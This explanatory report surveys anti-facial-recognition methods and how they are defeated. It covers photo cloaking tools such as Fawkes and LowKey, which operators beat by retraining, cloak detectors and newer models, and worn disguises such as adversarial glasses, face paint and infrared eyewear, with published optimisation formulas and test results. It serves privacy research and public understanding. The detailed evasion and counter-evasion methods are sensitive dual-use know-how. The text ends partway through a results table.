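This retraining can also happen by accident. Many people have both cloaked and uncloaked photos online because they forgot to cloak some or a friend posted uncloaked ones. An extractor trained on scraped copies of these photos learns to group each person's cloaked and uncloaked photos together, even if its operator doesn't know about Fawkes.

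An operator can also train a model to detect cloaked photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a small image classifier on clean and cloaked photos of 25 people and tested it on 20 others. For LowKey and for Fawkes at its highest setting, 99.8% of the photos it flagged were cloaked, and it flagged 99.8% of the cloaked photos. At the lowest Fawkes setting, it still flagged 98.4% of the cloaked photos. An operator can use such a detector to discard cloaked photos and keep any clean ones the user has online.

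Classifiers didn't always detect cloaking by a tool they hadn't been trained on. One trained on Fawkes caught almost all LowKey photos, but one trained on LowKey caught only 43.9% of Fawkes photos. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* notes that researchers have found ways around many detectors, and that several detectors built for object recognition often fail on feature extractors. A new tool might therefore go unnoticed for a while, but once it is public, the operator can train a detector on it and check the photos already collected.

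### An operator who waits

The second operator in the study knows nothing about cloaking. When a better recognition model comes out, this operator adopts it and runs the stored photos through it. In his slides, Carlini sums up this strategy as "just wait".

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues first checked whether adversarial perturbations lose their effect over time in ordinary image recognition. They took four models that led the field in 2015 and altered photos of everyday objects until the right answer was never among the models' combined top five guesses. They then tested the same altered photos on newer models.

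| Model | Date | Correct on normal photos | Correct on altered photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| Dual Path Networks-107 | July 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2019 | 82% | 26% |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The altered photos became less effective, though not steadily. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call the attack "near-ineffective" against later models, which overstates these figures, since the newest model still lost 26 percentage points. But the software can identify someone if the cloak fails on just one photo.

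The face tools did worse. Fawkes 0.3 gave substantial protection against only one of the seven extractors, its own surrogate. Fawkes 1.0 had a 100% protection rate against its newer surrogate, Celeb1M. It also worked against three other established extractors but failed against MagFace, a face recognition model from March 2021. MagFace was trained on the same photo collection as Celeb1M, so a newer training method was enough to defeat the cloak.

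LowKey, which uses several surrogates, protected users against MagFace and all the older extractors. It failed against a version of CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI that learns by matching pictures with captions. CLIP is not a face recognition system, and as released it recognised only 83% of clean FaceScrub pictures. LowKey's protection rate against it was just 29%. Training CLIP further on faces raised its accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance to cloaks. The team therefore blended the two versions, averaging each of the network's internal numbers:

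θ = 0.6 · θ_tuned + 0.4 · θ_CLIP

A model that blended CLIP's original weights with its weights after face training recognised 92% of clean pictures and reduced LowKey's protection to 16%.

That is about double the error rate for people without cloaks, so LowKey still had some effect. This is weaker evidence for waiting than the Fawkes result, because the team had to build the model themselves and knew of no recognition system that used CLIP. An operator who had never heard of LowKey might not have chosen that blend. But the result shows that a model good enough to recognise faces and largely resistant to LowKey could be made from parts available within months of the tool's release.

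### Fawkes and Microsoft's Azure Face

The best evidence from a commercial service concerns Azure Face, where the Fawkes team reported 100% protection in 2020. In January 2021, two students independently tested Fawkes 0.3.1 on Azure Face (Janssen and Carton, 2021, *An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications*). They took 101 photos of one of themselves, enrolled 70 of them along with photos of 40 other people, and used the remaining 31, uncloaked, as query images.

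| Cloaks on the enrolled photos | Query images identified | Azure's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 of 31 | 96.6% |
| Lowest setting | 31 of 31 | 93.1% |
| Middle setting | 31 of 31 | 88.9% |
| Highest setting | 31 of 31 | 79.3% |

Azure named the right person every time, even with 83 more people in the database. The cloaks lowered Azure's confidence, so they were still shifting the embeddings, but not far enough. Janssen and Carton point out that another confidence threshold could have changed the outcome. At 80%, for example, Azure would probably have rejected many matches to the heavily cloaked photos while accepting nearly all matches to the clean ones. But the operator sets the threshold and can lower it when looking for one person.

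On 28 January 2021 the Fawkes team announced that Microsoft had changed the model behind Azure. They said their experiments seemed to show that the new model had been trained to resist the released version of Fawkes. Wenger was less sure a few months later, telling MIT Technology Review in *How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies* (2021), "We don’t know what happened." The article suggests that Microsoft might have changed its algorithm, or that the service might have seen so many cloaked photos from Fawkes users that it learned to recognise them. Both explanations fit the study, the first as a case of the operator who waits and the second as accidental retraining.

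The team released Fawkes 1.0 in April 2021 and said it worked against Azure again. The new version used a newer surrogate model and chose among models at random when it made a cloak, according to Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023). By then people had downloaded the program about half a million times. Version 1.0 could protect the photos they posted from then on, but the ones they had cloaked with version 0.3 were already online.

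### A timetable of tools and defeats

LWN's *Image "Cloaking" for Personal Privacy* (2020) dates the announcement of Fawkes to 22 July 2020. The table lists each tool's release date beside the date of a model or service that defeated it.

| Tool | Released | Defeated by | Date of that model or service | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 | July 2020 | ArcFace, an extractor | 2018 | already public |
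| Fawkes 0.3 | July 2020 | Azure Face, after a change | by January 2021 | six months |
| Fawkes 0.3 | July 2020 | MagFace | March 2021 | eight months |
| LowKey | January 2021 | CLIP, after training on faces | January 2021 | same month |
| Fawkes 1.0 | April 2021 | MagFace | March 2021 | already public |

For the Azure row, Janssen and Carton used the minor update 0.3.1. For LowKey, the date is CLIP's own, since the team built the face-trained version of CLIP later.

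Three of the five defeats did not involve a future model. MagFace appeared a month before Fawkes 1.0, so the cloak failed to transfer to a model that its designers could in principle have tested. The timetable is therefore weaker evidence about ageing than it first appears. These failures are worse for users, though, because they mean a cloak may offer no protection even on the day the user posts the photo. Azure is the only system in the table that a tool first worked against and later stopped working against.

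### What happens to Ana's photos

The three-person example shows how a clean photo or a new model undoes earlier cloaking. Ana's street picture is at (0.8, 0.6), her clean photos are at (1, 0), and her cloaked ones are at (0.6, −0.8). Suppose she has ten photos online and the operator matches the street picture to the nearest photo. Suppose a newer extractor also resists her cloaks and places her cloaked photos at about (0.995, −0.1), close to where the clean ones would be. For simplicity, everyone else's embedding stays the same.

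| Ana's stored photos | Operator's extractor | Ana's best similarity | Ben's similarity | Result at threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cloaked | The original one | 0 | 0.6 | No match |
| Nine cloaked, one clean | The original one | 0.8 | 0.6 | Ana |
| Ten cloaked | A newer one that resists the cloak | 0.74 | 0.6 | Ana |
| Five with an old cloak, five with a new one | One that resists only the old cloak | 0.74 | 0.6 | Ana |

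If one of ten photos is uncloaked, the cloaks on the other nine are useless, because the software uses only the closest match. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues likewise found that, with real photos, a single uncloaked picture greatly reduced the protection from each of the tools, even when all the others were cloaked.

How much one clean picture helps the operator depends on the matching method. If the operator averaged Ana's ten embeddings into one, the nine cloaked photos would dominate, and the average's similarity to the street picture would be only 0.08. One clean picture would also help less if the operator trained a classifier on all her photos, which is probably why the Fawkes team's own tests had suggested that a user could have a few clean photos online and still be protected. The University of Chicago reported that Shawn Shan, who led the work, advised people with many old photos online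 to post even more pictures, all cloaked, to improve the ratio. This doesn't help against nearest-neighbour matching, however many cloaked photos they add. If a later model defeats the cloaks, the added photos also give the operator more usable pictures.

For the last row of the table, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the effect of updating Fawkes. They cloaked half of a user's photos with version 0.3 and the other half with version 1.0, then tested them on Celeb1M, the extractor that version 1.0 defeats completely. The protection rate was 6% because the software matched the clean query images to the photos with the older cloaks. People who switched to the new version therefore gained almost nothing against that extractor.

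Most adults also have uncloaked photos from before 2020. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that an operator could avoid cloaks by keeping only pictures posted before the first tools came out and matching new pictures against them for years. When Fawkes appeared, Ton-That told Hill that there were "billions of unmodified photos on the internet" and that it was almost certainly too late. He also said that Fawkes did not interfere with his system, but his evidence was weak because he had run a version of Hill's test, which showed a cloaked photo to a service that already held clean ones, whereas Fawkes works by corrupting the stored photos. Nobody outside Clearview has published a test of cloaked photos in its database.

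### Can a better tool escape the argument?

According to a review in ICLR Blogposts, the conference's reviewers were reluctant to accept that the problem had no technical solution. The review argues that a temporary technical fix would still be useful while laws catch up. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues considered several ways a user might do better.

Operators can resist cloaks without losing accuracy on other people's photos by running two models. A cloak-resistant model may be slightly less accurate on those photos, and because few people use cloaks, operators might not adopt one on its own. The blended CLIP model, for example, was 92% accurate, compared with 96.6% for MagFace. The combined software uses the more accurate model first and switches to the resistant one if the best match scores below a set similarity. A cloak moves stored photos far away from all real faces, so a clean picture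 of a cloaked user finds no close match in the accurate model and passes to the resistant one. Fewer than 2% of clean pictures needed the second model, and the combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone while remaining highly resistant to cloaks.

If a person reads the results, the software can also return each model's best candidate. This worked much better than returning MagFace's best two, because the resistant models make different mistakes.

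Users could try to fool the two-model system by cooperating. If Ana cloaked her photos so that their embeddings matched those of Ben's uncloaked photos, the software would match a street picture of Ben to Ana with a high score and never run the resistant model. The operator could run a cloak detector on the matched photo and switch models if it found a cloak. Users would then also have to evade a detector they hadn't seen.

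A more promising idea is secret randomness. Retraining works because the cloaks on the operator's practice photos resemble those on the user's photos. If the tool gave each user a secret random ingredient that made their cloaks unlike everyone else's, an operator who trained on other people's cloaks might learn nothing useful about that user's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues accept that this could stop the adaptive operator, but they describe designing such a tool as an open problem. The random choice of models in Fawkes 1.0 was not enough, since training on 50 people's cloaks defeated it. Secret randomness would also not stop an operator who waits for a newer model, because that model can resist a cloak without having been trained on it.

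Some of the experiment's limits favoured the operator. The photos came from tidy, correctly labelled collections of celebrities, and a scraper's labels are messier. The database held 530 people, while Clearview's holds billions of photos. A newer model may only partly undo a photo's cloaking, which could be enough to rank the right person first among 530 people but not among millions.

Other conditions favoured the user. The photos were already cropped and aligned, so the cloaks did not have to survive the operator's own processing. All of the user's photos were cloaked, which is rarely true of a real person. The team also counted a search as successful only if the right person came first, although police may look through 50 candidates. These limits make the exact percentages uncertain, but they matter less to the argument about the order of moves, which depends only on the operator being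 able to keep photos and change models.

### Tests since 2021

More recently, researchers have found that a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, can weaken a cloak. The process adds random noise to the photo in small steps until the noise swamps the perturbation, then removes both to recover a natural-looking picture. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) describes such models as robust purification tools and proposes a cloak that weakens their effect. An operator can purify a photo without training anything or knowing which tool the user had. A cloak that resists today's purifiers can still fail against a better one later, just as a cloak that resists today's extractors can fail against a later extractor.

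Cleaning does not always remove the protection. *AEGIS* (2025) protects three-dimensional face avatars and tests them under 49 kinds of processing, including blur, compression, noise removal and neural networks that restore damaged faces. One version, which spreads the perturbation unevenly over the face to preserve its appearance, kept recognition software from confirming the person's identity in about 95% of cases on average. The most aggressive cleaning raised the match rate to only 15%. However, these avatars can carry a stronger perturbation than most people would accept in a holiday photo, and the tests did not include retraining the recognition model.

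Two studies from 2026 tested Fawkes. One of them, *AuraMask*, the study of decorative photo filters, compared its filters with Fawkes and LowKey by checking whether recognition models still accepted an altered photo as the same person as its original. Two of the three models accepted more than 92% of the Fawkes photos and about 97% of the LowKey photos. The third accepted 64.3% of the Fawkes photos and 47.0% of the LowKey photos. This is a hard test for a cloak because the two pictures differ only in the perturbation, and a different photo of the same person would have been easier to separate from the cloaked one. Even so, the results show that neither tool moved the embedding much on two of the models.

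*Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) generated pictures of faces from the embeddings of photos cloaked with Fawkes at its middle setting. MobileFace, a recognition model designed for phones and tablets, still matched the generated faces to the right person at a high rate, so the embedding of a cloaked photo retains much of what identifies a person.

Newer cloaks have had easier tests. Yahn and colleagues tested FaceCloak, the single-mask tool from 2026, against ten recognition models, the newest from 2021. All ten are convolutional networks, an older design that builds up its picture of a face from small neighbouring patches. None is a transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of an image directly. The CLIP model that defeated LowKey is a transformer. FaceCloak's masks mostly survived blur, compression and changes in brightness, but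 Yahn and colleagues did not test them against an operator who retrains on the tool's output, which an operator could do because the code is public.

No one appears to have repeated the 2021 test on a fixed set of cloaked photos with each new generation of face recognition models up to 2026, so nobody can say how many years a typical cloak lasts. Researchers have begun to revisit the early results. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) re-evaluates adversarial tools for facial privacy, with attention to the images and match thresholds used to score them. The available evidence suggests that Fawkes worked against Azure for months, and that in several pairings of tool and model the cloak never worked.

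Fawkes has hardly changed in the meantime. BGR dates the program's last update to May 2022, and Ecosyste.ms, which tracks public code, lists the last change in August 2023. BGR suggests that users test the program by uploading a cloaked photo and its original to a chatbot and asking whether they show the same person. A good result would be of little use because it would apply to one model on one day, and a later model could still recognize the person in the same photo.

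### Evasion reverses the order

Unlike someone who posts a cloaked photo, someone who disguises their face in front of a camera acts after the operator has installed a model. They can choose a disguise that works against that model and change the disguise when it stops working. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say this order favours the user.

This advantage depends on two conditions. The user must be able to find out whether the disguise works, which is difficult with a police camera that doesn't show the result. The operator must also match faces on the spot. If the operator keeps the video, the user can no longer change the disguise in it, as with a posted photo, and a later model can search the same recording. In the Columbia paint case, detectives worked back through recorded footage from 21 camera angles, which they could have searched again with any software they acquired later.

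## Can glasses, makeup, masks or light hide a face from a camera?

A disguise worn on the face can defeat facial recognition at either of two steps. It can keep the detector from finding a face, so the software has no embedding to search the database with. Or it can shift the embedding of a face the detector does find, so the search returns nobody or the wrong person. A disguise built for one step often does nothing at the other, because the program that detects faces and the program that computes embeddings have different weaknesses.

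### Makeup against older face detectors

CV Dazzle, the best-known face disguise, is designed to keep software from detecting a face. Adam Harvey writes in *CV Dazzle* that he developed it in 2010 for his master's thesis at New York University. He designed it to defeat the Viola-Jones detector, then the most widely used program for finding faces. The name refers to the bold shapes painted on First World War battleships to obscure their size and direction.

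Viola-Jones slides a window over the image and compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles inside it. Yamada, Gohshi and Echizen (2013), in *Privacy Visor*, give the value of one comparison as

h(r₁, r₂) = s(r₁) − s(r₂)

where s(r₁) is the average brightness of a rectangle that is normally light in a face, such as the cheeks, and s(r₂) is that of one that is normally dark, such as the eyes. Suppose the cheeks average 180 on a scale of 0 to 255 and the eyes 90. The difference of 90 counts in favour of a face. If the wearer paints the cheeks dark, so that they average 80, the difference becomes −10 and counts against one. The detector groups such comparisons into 20 to 25 stages and discards the window as soon as one stage fails, so a disguise has to defeat only one of them.

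To find out what the detector relied on, Harvey ran a search program that generated the images the detector rated most face-like. They had dark areas around the eyes, matching left and right halves, a steady nose bridge and a shadow under the nose. His designs use makeup and hair to reverse the light and dark areas, cover part of the nose bridge and make the two halves differ. He tested five designs on four versions of the detector. Four blocked every version, and the fifth blocked all but the one for faces in profile. The first designs also worked against Facebook's photo tagger and Google's Picasa, according to DIS Magazine's *How to Hide from Machines*. All these results came from still photos lit and posed much like passport pictures. Harvey warns that overhead light moves the shadows and changes the result.

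Harvey's original designs don't work against neural detectors, which learn their own features from large numbers of photos, including photos of faces that are shadowed, turned or partly covered. These detectors assess the whole face together, so reversing a few contrasts no longer prevents detection. Harvey says the older Viola-Jones detector disappeared from security systems between 2013 and 2016, which gave his designs a useful life of three to six years. He has advised against wearing them since 2016. In 2020 he published two new designs aimed at neural networks, and he says such designs must break up the geometric relationships between parts of the face. His table of test results covers only the old designs.

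### Glasses that change the match

Printed glasses can make a system identify the wrong person, though it still detects the face. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues computed a pattern for the front of eyeglass frames, printed it on glossy paper for about 22 cents and stuck it onto a real pair. They tested the glasses on neural networks that choose a name from a fixed list of people, and they knew everything about these networks, including their internal parameters.

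To avoid recognition, the program looks for a pattern r that solves

minimise −Σ loss(f(x + r), c) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

Here x is a photo of the wearer, f is the network and c is the wearer's correct name. The loss is small when the network gives the right name and large when it doesn't, so the minus sign makes the program search for patterns that cause mistakes. The sum runs over a set of photos of the wearer, because a pattern fitted to one photo might fail on another. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight two terms that make the pattern printable.

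TV, for total variation, measures how abruptly the colours change:

TV(r) = Σ √[ (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² ]

where rᵢ,ⱼ is the pixel in row i and column j. It is low when neighbouring pixels are alike. Cameras blur sharp differences between adjacent pixels, and a smooth pattern also looks more like an ordinary pair of glasses.

The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours the printer cannot make. Sharif and colleagues printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the result to 30 printable colours. A pixel's score is the product of its distances from those 30 colours, so it is zero if the pixel matches any of them. They also corrected for the difference between the colour requested and the colour printed.

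The wearers were three of the paper's authors. The table shows how often the networks misidentified them.

| Wearer | Network that knew 10 people | Network that knew 143 people |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 97.2% | 100% |
| Third | 80.0%, with larger frames | 100% |

The third wearer's ordinary-sized frames never fooled the smaller network. He was the only one of the three who wore glasses in its training photos, and Sharif and colleagues suspect that it associated glasses with him. Larger frames, covering 10% of the image instead of about 6%, did fool it but were easier to notice. Making the network identify a wearer as a particular other person was harder. Four of six attempts worked in at least 87% of photos, and the other two worked in about one photo in six.

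Three people are too few to show how often the glasses would work for others. Each stood at a fixed distance from the camera, with a neutral expression, in a room without outside windows. Sharif and colleagues point out that someone walking down a street cannot control the light or the distance. A pedestrian would also lack a copy of the operator's network.

### Why a change that works in a file can fail on a face

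Sharif and colleagues also tried changing the whole face in a digital photo. This fooled the network every time, with an average change of 1.7 brightness steps per pixel. They then measured how much a pattern's colours shift when someone prints and scans it. The average error was 22.9 steps, which would have hidden such small changes.

Colour is only part of the problem with wearing a pattern on the face. The lens, the viewing angle and the light all change how the pattern appears in the image, whereas a cloaked photo reaches the software pixel for pixel, apart from any resizing and compression. Glasses slip, and turning the head squeezes the pattern on one side and hides it on the other. At a distance, the camera merges neighbouring colours. The pattern works because its many small values push the embedding in one direction, and each of these effects changes some of those values.

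The usual remedy is to simulate the disturbances while computing the pattern. Cohen and Sharif (2023), in *Accessorize in the Dark*, used it on glasses meant to fool recognition systems that work in near-infrared light, just beyond what people can see. Their program looks for a pattern δ that solves

maximise E[ L(f(t₁(x + t₂(δ)))) ] − ω₁ · TV(δ) − ω₂ · NPS(δ)

E is the average over many random disturbances. L rises as the photo's embedding moves away from the wearer's stored embedding and towards the nearest one belonging to someone else. The disturbance t₂ changes only the glasses, rotating them by up to two degrees, shifting them by up to two pixels, resizing them by up to 2% and adding noise. The disturbance t₁ affects the face and glasses together, and comes from photos of the wearer with slightly different poses, distances and lighting. The constants ω₁ and ω₂ again weight smoothness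 and printability. For an infrared camera, the printable range ran only from 40 to 180 of the 255 grey levels.

In physical tests, these glasses prevented correct identification in 98.3% of attempts, and in 96.7% against a model trained to resist such accessories. The designers again computed the pattern with full access to the models, but they report that patterns often transferred from one infrared model to another.

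Both teams confined the pattern to the frames and let it take any printable colour, instead of using the faint changes that cloaking tools make. That is why the pattern still worked on camera. The simulation covers only the variations its designers think of, and a person's head turns far more than two degrees on a walk.

### Hats, stickers and masks

Sharif and colleagues added a winter hat, a blond wig, glasses, bright contact lenses and dark marks under the eyes to photos of 20 faces. After they made small further changes to the pixels, the Viola-Jones face detector missed all 20. Without the accessories, it missed 19, with pixel changes about five times as large. The researchers did this only on a computer, and Viola-Jones has since fallen out of use.

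Researchers from Alibaba and three universities made a ball cap that projects a computed infrared pattern onto the wearer's face, according to Freethink's *The anti-facial recognition fashion statement*. Freethink writes that the cap "completely crashes the algorithm" but gives no numbers to show how often it works.

*FACESEC*, a framework for testing how well recognition models resist attack, includes face stickers with computed patterns and a grid of coloured squares on a face mask. It can also compute one pattern meant to work on many people's photos. Cohen and Sharif tested masks and stickers against infrared systems, only in simulation, and found both less effective than glasses. A plain mask works by hiding part of the face, but some places forbid it. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) developed seven disguises from lab trials and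 first tested them on 14 people as they walked.

### One face-paint pattern for everybody

Most of these devices are hard for an ordinary person to make. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) lists others that need a fitted 3D-printed mask, a projector or a separate calculation for each wearer. The paper's own method, developed at the University of Luxembourg with funding from the Luxembourg Army, produces a single pattern that anyone can copy with face paint.

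They simplified the pattern until a person could paint it. It consists of stripes or chevrons (V shapes), and the program can change only their width, angle and colours. No stripe may be narrower than a sixteenth of the image, because nobody could paint dozens of fine lines accurately. The program cuts the pattern to the shape of the face and blends it with the photo:

painted photo = 0.6 × original photo + 0.4 × pattern

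It then computes the cosine similarity between the embedding of the painted photo and another embedding of the same person, and averages this over many people. Averaging makes the pattern general, since it has to lower the similarity for all of them. For up to 500 rounds, the program adjusts the width, angle and colours to lower the average, and it keeps the version that the model recognised least often. Borsukiewicz and colleagues repeated this from ten random starting points on each of four recognition models. In a second version, they restricted the colours to a chosen set, for settings such as the military where the wearer must not stand out.

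The tests used ten models: seven convolutional networks and three transformers, the newer design. The score was the share of same-person photo pairs that a model still accepted as a match. This is one-to-one matching, so the score does not directly measure how well a model searches a database.

For a realistic simulation, Borsukiewicz and colleagues used ChatGPT's image generator to paint the patterns onto 92 photos of 32 people. The models still recognised the faces almost perfectly when the generator reproduced photos without a pattern, so the generator was not disguising anyone. The researchers then painted 20 volunteers of varied ethnic backgrounds with water-based paint and paint sticks, which took five to ten minutes per pattern. They took 1,120 photos in five poses at two distances, with no paint, a random pattern and two computed patterns. The table gives the results for the more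 effective computed pattern, a chevron design with unrestricted colours.

| Model | Type | Random pattern, real faces | Computed pattern, generated images | Computed pattern, real faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | Convolutional | 90.8% | 16.2% | 48.7% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | Convolutional | 90.0% | 3.5% | 55.3% |
| IResNet50, trained on SFace (synthetic faces) | Convolutional | 90.2% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
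| IResNet50, trained on IDiff-Face (synthetic faces) | Convolutional | 90.7% | 36.5% | 78.7% |
| IResNet50, trained on real faces | Convolutional | 95.7% | 31.0% | 80.1% |
| IResNet100 | Convolutional | 98.4% | 11.7% | 95.0% |
| IResNet18 | Convolutional | 99.0% | 16.8% | 97.2% |
| TransFace | Transformer | 97.1% | 49.7% | 90.7% |
| SwinFace | Transformer | 98.5% | 48.7% | 94.1% |
| EdgeFace | Transformer | 98.4% | 44.2% | 94.4% |
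| Average | | 94.9% | 26.2% | 80.2% |

Without paint, the average on real faces was 99.5%. The computed pattern therefore made the models miss about one pair in five, compared with one in twenty for random paint. In the generated images, it made them miss nearly three in four.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that transformers resist the paint much better than convolutional networks. The results on generated images clearly support this, since every transformer accepted more pairs than every convolutional network. The evidence from real faces is weaker, because two convolutional networks, IResNet18 and IResNet100, did better than all three transformers. The large drops were mostly in two FaceNet models and two models trained on synthetic faces. TransFace, a transformer, learned from the same photo collection as the three IResNets trained on real faces, and its score fell within their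 range. Training data may therefore matter as much as the type of network.

The simulation ranked patterns better than it ranked models. It correctly identified the best pattern, but it placed IResNet100 among the easiest models to fool, and on real faces that model was the second hardest. Someone who chose a pattern because it fooled a particular model in simulation could be badly wrong about how well it would work on the street.

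Part of the gap may come from inaccurate paint colours. Borsukiewicz and colleagues simulated small painting errors and found that most changed a model's score by less than one percentage point. But they varied each colour by at most 4 of 255 steps. Sharif and colleagues measured a printing error more than five times as large, and a person mixing paint by hand is unlikely to match colours more accurately than a printer.

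The test conditions also made recognition easier. Each volunteer's photos all came from the same day, in even light and at high quality, and the team tuned each model's threshold to that day's unpainted photos. The paint moved the similarity scores towards the threshold but often not past it. Several volunteers could not unlock their phones while painted, which the team attributes to phones' strict thresholds. The team expects the paint to work better in a search among millions or billions of people, where strangers' embeddings are closer together. This is plausible, but the team did not test it. If a search lists candidates without applying a threshold, an investigator could still find a painted person whose score has fallen only a little.

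An operator can also train its system against a pattern published for everybody, by overlaying the design on its own labelled photos, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did with the output of cloaking tools. Nobody has reported trying this with the camouflage. Harvey expects this kind of response, and he said of neural networks in HOLO's *Resistance Can Only Happen at a Collective Level* (2021) that "attacking makes them stronger".

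A 404 Media article, excerpted in beSpacific's *The State of Anti-Surveillance Design*, calls face paint "no longer useful for evading those, or any, systems". The FaceNet results contradict "any", but the description is close to right for the strongest models in the table. Borsukiewicz and colleagues themselves write that covering the face gives simpler and stronger anonymity, and they present the paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive.

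### Infrared glasses and visors

Some eyewear uses light that people cannot see. Human vision ends at a wavelength of about 780 nanometres, while digital camera sensors can respond up to about 1,100. Yamada and colleagues used this difference in their Privacy Visor, a pair of goggles with 11 infrared lamps around the eyes and nose. The lamps brighten areas that are normally dark in the patterns the Viola-Jones algorithm uses to detect faces.

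Researchers photographed ten people wearing goggles fitted with infrared lamps, from distances of 1 to 20 metres and from the front and up to 20 degrees to the side. With the lamps off, the software found every face seen from the front at less than 16 metres. With the lamps on, it found none at any distance or angle. The dim room and the camera's long exposure, a tenth of a second, helped the lamps stand out. The goggles needed a battery and did not work against professional cameras, which did not register infrared, according to NII Today's *Get Control of Personal Data Back in Our Hands* (2014).

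The makers then built a visor without lamps, which reflects overhead light into the camera to brighten the area around the eyes. At a demonstration reported in CIO's *How Japan's Privacy Visor fools face-recognition cameras*, a recognition program could identify a person in sunglasses but not in the visor. The visor still works by disrupting the contrasts that Viola-Jones uses, so, like CV Dazzle, it is weak against a neural detector.

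Today's anti-recognition glasses work against cameras that supply their own infrared light. Phones use infrared for face unlocking, security cameras use it to see in the dark, and some door-entry systems use it to depend less on room lighting. A lens that absorbs or reflects infrared appears black in the camera's image and hides the eyes. A reflective frame sends the light back at the camera, and the glare can wash out the face.

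Reflectacles, a company that sells both types, claims that its frames "erase your facial biometrics" in low light and that wearers cannot log in with Apple's Face ID by day or night. It illustrates these claims with its own demonstration images. Zenni Optical, a large online retailer, introduced a pink-tinted coating called ID Guard as "a shield for your face". The coating reflects up to 80% of near-infrared wavelengths, according to Optometric Management's *Zenni Optical Launches Infrared Blocking Lens Coating*. Zenni concedes in *Can These Lenses Really Disrupt Facial Recognition* that the lenses do not block all infrared, and the article gives no recognition rate.

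An independent test of the Zenni lenses confirmed part of the claim. In 404 Media's *Zenni’s Anti-Facial Recognition Glasses are Eyewear for Our Paranoid Age*, the reporter could not unlock an iPhone while wearing them, and infrared cameras showed the wearer's eyes as black. But the reporter judged that a photo taken with an ordinary camera in daylight would still have a good chance of producing a match. The lenses let visible light through so that the wearer can see, and ordinary cameras can therefore photograph the eyes behind them.

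Doud (2025), reporting on the test for the technology site Techlicious, writes that most facial recognition uses infrared. Phone unlocking does, but Clearview and similar services search ordinary photos from the web, and a bystander's phone takes pictures in visible light, so the lenses don't protect against either.

At night, when a security camera switches to infrared, the lenses change the picture. They still may not prevent a match, because a police search can use a looser threshold than a phone does, and the nose, mouth and jaw remain visible. The glasses that Cohen and Sharif tested against infrared systems not only darkened the eyes but also carried a pattern computed to move the face's embedding towards another person's.

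## How do worn disguises fare on people walking past cameras, and against newer models?

Researchers tested most of the disguises described so far on people who stood still in even light and faced the camera. Someone crossing a station moves through changing light and is usually filmed from above. Petrelli and colleagues filmed people walking in disguise. Months later, they ran the same recordings through newer recognition models, and several disguises that had worked against the older models failed.

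### Seven disguises from 120 ideas

The team started from what people might think of wearing rather than from known weaknesses of the software. Six professional product designers produced 120 ideas in two hours. The researchers merged these into 50 and, in spring 2021, tested mock-ups on themselves using two open-source recognition models. An idea passed only if it defeated every combination of camera and model, and 19 did.

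Masks and false skin patches that left the eyes and the bridge of the nose visible failed. Most of the make-up also failed, though one geometric design worked. Every disguise that worked hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose, and the researchers inferred that the software depends on that area far more than on the mouth and chin.

They then built seven disguises for volunteers. Three were snoods (fabric tubes worn around the neck and pulled up over the face) made from tights and printed with lines, blobs or crosses. The fourth was a pair of dusty safety goggles, which they added because a researcher could not unlock a phone while wearing them. The other three were electronic: glasses that shine light at the camera, a straw hat with a ring of white LEDs under the brim, and a cap that plays coloured lights over the face.

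The glasses and the cap were weaker than their lab versions. The original glasses used ultraviolet LEDs and worked very well, but they were bulky and had trailing wires, so the volunteers wore a pair with four points of visible light instead. The cap replaced a small projector that cast a geometric pattern onto the face. Petrelli and colleagues say it was a mistake to put comfort before the technology, and their results for these two devices are weak evidence of what stronger light could do.

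### A hall, a corridor and a gate

In the first test, 14 white participants walked past three cameras. One hung high in the corner of a large hall, like a typical security camera. Another pointed down from above a corridor door, where ceiling spotlights made the light change quickly. The third faced the walker, as at passport control. Each person walked with a bare face, in each snood, in the goggles, and in each of the three electronic devices switched off and on, for a total of 11 conditions.

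At the gate, both models recognised every bare face and more than 70% of the people wearing each of seven disguises. In the hall, the better model, Facenet512, recognised more than 70% of people only when their faces were bare or they wore the straw hat with its lights off. In the corridor, it also recognised more than 70% of those wearing the lined snood. That result may be due to chance, since there were only 14 people and the lined snood was the best disguise in the later gate test.

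The high camera and uneven light therefore accounted for part of the disguise's effect. Petrelli and colleagues ran all their later tests at the gate, where recognition is easier for the software, so nobody knows whether newer models would also have overcome the disguise in the hall.

### The same footage with newer software

For the main test, in July 2023, the team filmed 39 people at the gate. Of these, 22 were white, nine were from India (labeled brown in the study), and eight were from Nigeria (labeled black). The team filmed each person under 11 conditions, for a total of 429 clips. The reference database held one good frontal photo of each person. The software took two frames per second, matched each face it found against the database, and gave the clip the name that came up most often.

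The researchers tested 54 combinations of six recognition models, three face detectors and three ways of measuring the distance between embeddings. When participants' faces were bare, the best combination recognised 100% of the white participants, 89% of the brown participants and 88% of the black participants.

In January 2024 they ran the clips through three other models. The most successful, QMagFace, builds on MagFace, the model that defeated Fawkes. It rates the quality of each face image, including its lighting and pose, and uses that rating when comparing two faces. The table gives the share of clips that the best configuration recognised in each round.

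| Disguise | White (22 people), 2023 → 2024 | Brown (9 people), 2023 → 2024 | Black (8 people), 2023 → 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
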